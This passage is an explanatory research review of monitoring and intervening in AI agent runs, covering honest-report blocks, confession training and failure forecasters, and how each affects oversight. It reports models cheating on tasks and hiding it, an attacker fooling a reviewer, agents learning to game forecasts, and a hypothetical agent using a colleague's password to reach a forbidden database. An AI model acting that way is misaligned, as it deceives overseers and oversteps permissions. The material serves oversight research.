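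Dietz and colleagues also tried to measure how much a reviewer relies on knowledge of its own reasoning. They gave a smaller model answers paired with the wrong system prompts. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points for a reviewer trained on the model's own answers and by 4.5 points for one trained on another model's answers. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge and the remaining 4.5 points to surface clues, but describe this split as approximate. On a third model, the adapter scored 93.9% on familiar kinds of misbehaviour and 90.6% on new ones, compared with 88.2% and 81.0% for linear probes.

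The training data were single-turn English conversations, which are very different from long agent runs. Dietz and colleagues trained each 70-billion-parameter version once and reported results from the best of two to four prompts. The adapter rarely detected fabricated statistics unless its training had included them. An automated attacker that targeted the reviewer directly succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding one sentence protected a Qwen model through 50 attempts, but none of the variations protected a Gemma model.

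A developer could train the same kind of adapter to forecast whether a run will succeed. The adapter would have no control over the agent's actions, so it couldn't improve its score by making runs fail. The developer should train it on the outcomes of finished runs and avoid a reward that depends on halting. If low forecasts halt runs, and the reward is 0 for a halted run and a Brier penalty for a finished one, the adapter would maximize its reward by always forecasting low. Some runs with low forecasts still have to continue, because otherwise the adapter gets no examples of how they end.

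Training pressure can still reach an adapter with separate weights by the other routes. The adapter needs refitting when the underlying model changes, and it learns from gamed labels just as any head does. If its forecasts are used to halt runs during training, the agent may learn to write histories that lead the adapter to predict success.

### An output block trained only for honesty

A related idea is to keep a single set of weights but reserve part of the output for honest reports. The developer rewards this part only for honesty, so lying there never earns the model more reward. There is some precedent in current models, whose written reasoning sometimes contains plans to cheat that do not appear in the final answer.

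Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that anyone has yet gotten a model to treat a marked honest-only block differently from its normal answers. Marks's group tried several methods. For example, they trained the model to use an unusual style in the block, or to answer questions honestly there while lying in its normal answers to the same questions. None of these methods did better than training the model to be more honest in general and then asking for a report in the block. When the model had learned to lie about certain facts elsewhere, it also lied about them in the block.

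General honesty training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% on five kinds of test that differed from the training. Marks argues that such training works only on questions where the model would otherwise have lied. In a different group's experiment, a model's reports on its earlier answers were already honest before any training. Training it to report honestly had almost no effect unless the researchers also trained it to lie in those earlier answers.

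In OpenAI's work on confessions, a model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Marks's main objection is that nothing in the training tasks specifically encouraged dishonest confessions, so the improvement may come from more thorough reports.

Two of the OpenAI researchers, Boaz Barak and Gabe Wu, replied. Barak agreed that the tests weren't designed to provoke dishonest confessions and that the model confessed quite well without training. He was still cautiously optimistic about a separate honest channel, partly because the method works across all training tasks and so can be scaled up. Wu explained that training and testing used different judging prompts, which makes it less likely that the model had just learned what the judge scored highly. Marks then withdrew that explanation. But Wu also reported that the model showed no deliberate omissions before training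 either, which supports Marks's view that there was little dishonesty to remove.

The strongest evidence in the replies comes from a task where the model had to write a set number of words in each line and learned to fool a weak grader. The grader got worse at spotting the model's failures, while the share of failures that the model confessed rose to 100%. However, the researchers hadn't run the same training without the confession reward. Barak expected confessions to stay at their original level without it. Marks expected them to improve slightly anyway, because in unpublished experiments models that learned to cheat had not become more likely to hide it when asked.

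Later tests suggest that the dishonesty Marks wanted to train against occurs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught five frontier models cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. Such runs would make a good test for an honest-only block, because the overseer already knows what an honest report should contain.

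A success forecast is easier to train in this way than a confession because its label is the outcome, so no judge has to assess it. The developer can reward the forecast only for accuracy and the actions only for success. This removes the incentive to fail on purpose but doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. A similar separation kept the model of Damani and colleagues from giving up, but its forecasts distinguished right answers from wrong ones little better than chance.

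## Acting on a forecast of failure

When the forecast probability of success is low, an overseer can stop the run, undo the agent's last step, warn the agent, or hand the run to a person or a stronger model. Any of these can also interrupt a run that would have succeeded, so the benefit depends on both the accuracy of the forecast and how the agent responds to the interruption.

| Response | If the run would have failed | If the run would have succeeded |
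|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Saves the remaining computation | Loses a success |
| Roll back a step | The agent may choose a better action | The agent may abandon a correct action |
| Warn the agent | The agent may notice its mistake | The agent may abandon a sound approach |
| Call a person | The person may rescue the run | Wastes the person's time and delays the work |

### The break-even point

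Suppose a share $\pi$ of flagged runs would really fail. Intervening rescues a share $r$ of those runs and ruins a share $b$ of the others. The average gain in successes per flagged run is

$$\pi r - (1-\pi)\,b.$$

Take the illustrative values $\pi = 0.6$, $r = 0.15$ and $b = 0.3$. Of 100 flagged runs, 60 would fail, and the intervention rescues 9 of them. The other 40 would succeed, and the intervention ruins 12. The result is −0.03 per flagged run, so a flag that is usually right still does harm. Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even share

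$$\pi^* = \frac{b}{r+b},$$

which is 67% in this example.

The same monitor can be above this point on hard tasks and below it on easy ones. Suppose it flags 80% of failing runs and 20% of successful ones. Its flags are then right 86% of the time on tasks where the agent fails 60% of runs, but only 31% of the time on tasks where the agent fails 10%.

Stopping flagged runs for good rescues none of the failing ones and ruins all those that would have succeeded, so $r = 0$ and $b = 1$. The gain is then $-(1-\pi)$, which is never positive, so only the saved computation can justify stopping. Human review may ruin very few runs, but it takes time. If a review takes 15 minutes and rescues 30% of failing runs, each rescue takes on average 83 minutes of review when 60% of flags are correct and 250 minutes when 20% are.

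### An accurate critic that lowered success

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate failure prediction leads to fewer failures. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model as a critic on 7,636 steps from recorded agent runs. Its AUROC was 0.94 on new tasks, but this figure pools runs from only 21 tasks, so it may partly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks.

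The system intervened when the critic's estimated probability of failure exceeded 0.6, and it could do so at most three times in a run of up to 15 actions. In the rollback arm, it undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. In the warning arm, it left the action in place and warned the agent that it would probably fail. The researchers tried both arms with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones.

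The benchmarks were 100 questions from HotPotQA, 30 tasks from GAIA (which tests general-purpose assistants), and 202 household tasks from ALFWorld. The table gives success rates in percent. The success rate with raw probabilities is before the slash, and the rate with recalibrated probabilities is after it.

| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 / 54.7 | 51.3 / 49.7 |
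| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 / 68.7 | 67.3 / 66.7 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 / 38.5 | 34.7 / 36.7 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 / 12.2 | 8.9 / 10.0 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 / 27.8 | 23.3 / 31.1 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 / 16.7 | 12.2 / 14.4 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 / 6.9 | 8.6 / 7.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 / 15.0 | 15.3 / 13.4 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 / 15.8 | 15.3 / 16.5 |

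No intervention raised success on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost at least 25 points in every arm. On ALFWorld, where the agents failed most tasks anyway, the best result was a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen (p = 0.014). The paper says no intervention did harm there, but its results include three small drops.

A different threshold would not have helped. For Qwen on HotPotQA, the researchers tried six thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9, and success stayed between 43% and 54%, below the 57% without intervention. Intervening at random steps, as often as the critic did, gave 49% success, compared with 51% for the critic. Most of the damage therefore came from interrupting the agent, not from poor timing by the critic.

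Nearly all the losses on HotPotQA followed interventions in the first two steps of runs where the agent was about to succeed. After a rollback, the agent often dropped a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions. More detailed warnings, in which the agent's own model explained the suspected problem, raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

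Vasudev and colleagues also estimated that a perfect critic, which would trigger a rollback only in runs that would otherwise fail, would add 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotPotQA. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would add 6.7 to 11.0 points. An overseer with spare computation may therefore do better to run a second attempt, provided there is a reliable way to choose between the results.

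### A pilot before deployment

The paper proposes running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. The overseer measures the agent's ordinary failure rate $p$, the share $r$ of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and the share $d$ of successes that it turns into failures. These rates cover all tasks, flagged or not. The overseer deploys the intervention only if $p$ exceeds $d/(r+d)$ by a safe margin.

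In a 50-task pilot with Qwen on ALFWorld, $p$ was 89%, $r$ about 12% and $d$ about 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the pilot correctly predicted a gain on the full benchmark.

Within the pilot, this rule only checks whether the success rate went up, because $pr - (1-p)d$ is the difference between the success rates with and without intervention. Separate estimates of $r$ and $d$ are useful for predicting results on harder or easier tasks, if $r$ and $d$ stay the same there, but they can be very imprecise. At a success rate of 11%, one pass through 50 tasks contains only five or six successes from which to estimate $d$. Some of the apparent rescues and losses are also due to chance, since a repeated run can end differently without intervention.

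### Two restarts from the same alarms

Flags that are useless with one intervention can be helpful with a better one. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tested this on coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When a small monitor flagged a run, the agent started again with an empty history in one of two ways. A cold restart kept nothing from the flagged run, while the other version offered the earlier code edits as a patch that the agent could inspect, apply or ignore.

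The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B when the monitor was set to flag about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded.

| | Cold restart | Restart with the old edits |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that were right, $\pi$ | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Failing runs rescued, $r$ | 20.2% | 28.9% |
| Successful runs ruined, $b$ | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Break-even share, $\pi^*$ | 57.7% | 23.3% |
| Change in overall success | +0.2 points | +5.2 points |
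| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

The break-even formula reproduces both results. It gives a gain of 0.005 per flagged run for the cold restart and 0.134 for the restart that kept the old edits. Since the monitor flagged 38.8% of all runs, these are gains of 0.2 and 5.2 points overall. Keeping the edits helped mainly by protecting runs that the monitor had flagged by mistake.

Wang and colleagues also tested written feedback from a stronger model during the run. It raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter agent by 4.2 points but lowered the 27-billion-parameter agent's rate by 3.2 points. A warning system that helps the current agent could therefore reduce the success rate of the model that replaces it.

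### Valuing a forecast by what intervening changes

Two runs with the same chance of failure may need different responses. Suppose two coding runs each have a 20% chance of success if the agent continues. In one, the agent has misread the failing test, and a stronger model would succeed 80% of the time if it took over. In the other, a new model would have too little time to read the code and would always fail. If a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and stopping 0, continuing has an expected value of −0.6 in both runs. Handing over has an expected value of +0.6 in the first and −1 in the second. The overseer should hand over the first run and stop the second, but can't distinguish them using a perfectly calibrated forecast that gives 20% for both.

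Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, therefore measure the advantage of an intervention $i$ at history $h$ as

$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h),$$

where $Q$ is the expected result after each choice, including its costs.

To measure these results, they replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and from there tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and stopping. They scored each signal by its regret, the average gap between the best of the three results and the result of the response chosen with that signal. They changed only what the predictor learned to predict, and kept the input features, the type of predictor and the decision procedure the same. The last row uses two predictions, so its decision procedure differs slightly.

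| What the predictor learned | Regret (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 |
| The result of continuing | 0.451 |
| The difference between intervening and continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the intervention will succeed | 0.124 |
| The result of intervening | 0.094 |
| The results of both | 0.069 |

A better-calibrated signal can lead to worse decisions. The learned failure score had a calibration error of 0.06, far lower than the 0.463 of a separate confidence score. Yet when all the runs were pooled, decisions based on the confidence score had lower regret, 0.318 against 0.358. Recalibrating the confidence score cut its calibration error to 0.006 but left its regret at 0.318, because the runs stayed in the same order and an overseer free to choose the threshold had the same decisions available as before. Among points where the failure score was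 above 0.7, intervening was best for 46% and stopping was best for 48%, and the score could not distinguish between the two groups.

These tests used an idealised expert. Zhang and colleagues then ran 300 new ALFWorld tasks in which GPT-5.4 could take over from a small agent. Of these experiments, this was the closest to calling a person. A rule based on the failure score handed over 48% of runs, with a success rate of 37%. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35%, with a success rate of 45%. Handing over every run gave a success rate of 40%.

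The advantage is less impressive in absolute terms. When a failure subtracted as much from the score as a success added, the better controller averaged only 0.030 more than stopping every run at the first decision. On three other benchmarks, regret fell by between 0.019 and 0.076, compared with 0.396 in the corresponding comparison on ALFWorld. Collecting the training data also requires an environment that the overseer can replay, and it about doubles the compute needed to run each continuation. In one test, though, running only a quarter of the extra continuations preserved 92% of the benefit.

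### Stopping early to save computation

An overseer who only wants to save computation can use a much weaker forecast. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, derive the condition. Let $g$ be the share of running costs that stopping avoids, $m$ the monitor's cost as a share of the same total, and $k$ the share of successful runs it stops by mistake. The cost per solved task changes by the factor

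$$\frac{1 - g + m}{1 - k},$$

which is below 1 exactly when $g > m + k$.

The monitor is an ensemble of 7-billion-parameter language models that reads the agent's last three steps at regular intervals. On 425 SWE-bench Verified tasks attempted by GPT-5.6 Luna, it caught only 5.0% of the failing runs but still lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. It avoided roughly 7% of the running costs, but its checks cost about 1.5% as much as the runs, and it lost 1% of the successes. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the runs slightly better when used as the monitor, but its checks cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 for all the runs.

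Other systems use different signals:

- The monitor built by Wang and colleagues reads the issue and the last eight steps.
- Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, apply probes to the hidden states of small agents in each of the first six rounds.
- Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, stop a run when the agent itself declares the task impossible.
- Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStop*, use token probabilities, output length and repetition to save energy on laptops.

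| System | Saving | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 0–31% of the cost per solved task | 0–28% |
| Wang and colleagues | 15–20% of all tokens | About 5% (target) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 25–60% of generated tokens | About 10% (target) |
| Lin and colleagues | 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs | 1.6–4.2 points of overall success |
| Pham and colleagues | 15–20% of wasted energy | Under 5% |

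These savings are not directly comparable because each is measured against a different total. Pham and colleagues count the energy of a wrongly stopped run as waste. Suppose ten failing runs would each waste one unit of energy. Stopping four of them halfway saves two units, but stopping one good run halfway adds half a unit of waste, so waste falls by 15% instead of 20%.

Some of the savings require only a step count. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a rule that stopped runs only for taking too long saved 10% to 12% of tokens. The agents in *BAGEN* were also late to predict failure. On runs that failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget. Their forecasts had no consequences at the time, but an agent trained under a rule that halts runs when it predicts failure could learn to overstate its chances of success.

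A monitor can lower the cost per solved task while stopping many runs that would have succeeded. On the harder SWE-bench Pro tasks, the *StopLoss* monitor lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per solved task by 24.2% but stopped 40 of the model's 144 successful runs. Liang and colleagues had set the threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs on other tasks, but that limit did not hold on these.

An overseer can test the false-alarm rate on fresh runs before deployment, but a strict guarantee takes many successful runs. If the monitor keeps a true share $\rho$ of successful runs, the chance that it keeps all $n$ successful runs in the test is $\rho^n$. Ruan and colleagues calculate that the overseer needs 299 successful runs, and the monitor must keep all of them, to show with 95% confidence that it keeps at least 99% of successes, because $0.99^{299}$ is about 0.05.

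Choosing tasks well may save more tokens than stopping runs early. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* compared ways of allocating a fixed token budget in replays of recorded coding runs. With 2 million tokens, a policy that used another model's record to favour easy tasks that needed few tokens solved 162 tasks, while taking tasks in turn solved 53. In a separate test, adding an early-stopping monitor to such a policy did not improve results. To help, the monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, but real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. If a forecast mainly reflects task difficulty, the overseer can save more tokens by not starting hard tasks than by stopping them partway.

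### Failure is different from misconduct

A run can succeed at its task by unacceptable means. Suppose the coding agent finds a colleague's password in a configuration file and uses it to open a database it has no permission to access. The repair then works and passes every test. A success head should forecast a high probability of success for this run, and that forecast would be correct.

The *StopLoss* monitor is trained only on the checker's verdicts, so it learns to let runs that pass by unacceptable means continue. Early stopping can also raise the share of misconduct among finished runs. If 50 of 100 runs succeed properly, 10 pass by unacceptable means and 40 fail without misconduct, stopping 30 of those 40 raises the share from 10% to about 14%.

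Preventing harm also requires catching more cases, and catching them earlier, than saving computation does. The *StopLoss* monitor produced a net saving on SWE-bench Verified while missing 95% of failures, because a missed failure wastes no more computation than it would have without a monitor. But a monitor that misses 95% of harmful actions prevents almost none of the harm. An alarm halfway through a failing run still saves the remaining computation, but it comes too late if the agent has already copied a private database.

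The threshold for acting is different too. Let $q$ be the probability of a harmful action, $H$ the harm measured in completed tasks, and $s$ the chance that the run would otherwise succeed. Stopping is worthwhile when

$$qH > s.$$

If the harm equals the value of 100 completed tasks and the run has an 80% chance of success, the overseer should stop it once $q$ exceeds 0.8%. A threshold this low requires a detector that is accurate at very low probabilities and trained on labels for the agent's conduct, such as reviewed transcripts or records of forbidden actions.

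The response should also differ between failure and misconduct. Offering a failing run's edits to a fresh run helps, but if the first run engaged in misconduct, this could pass on tampered files.
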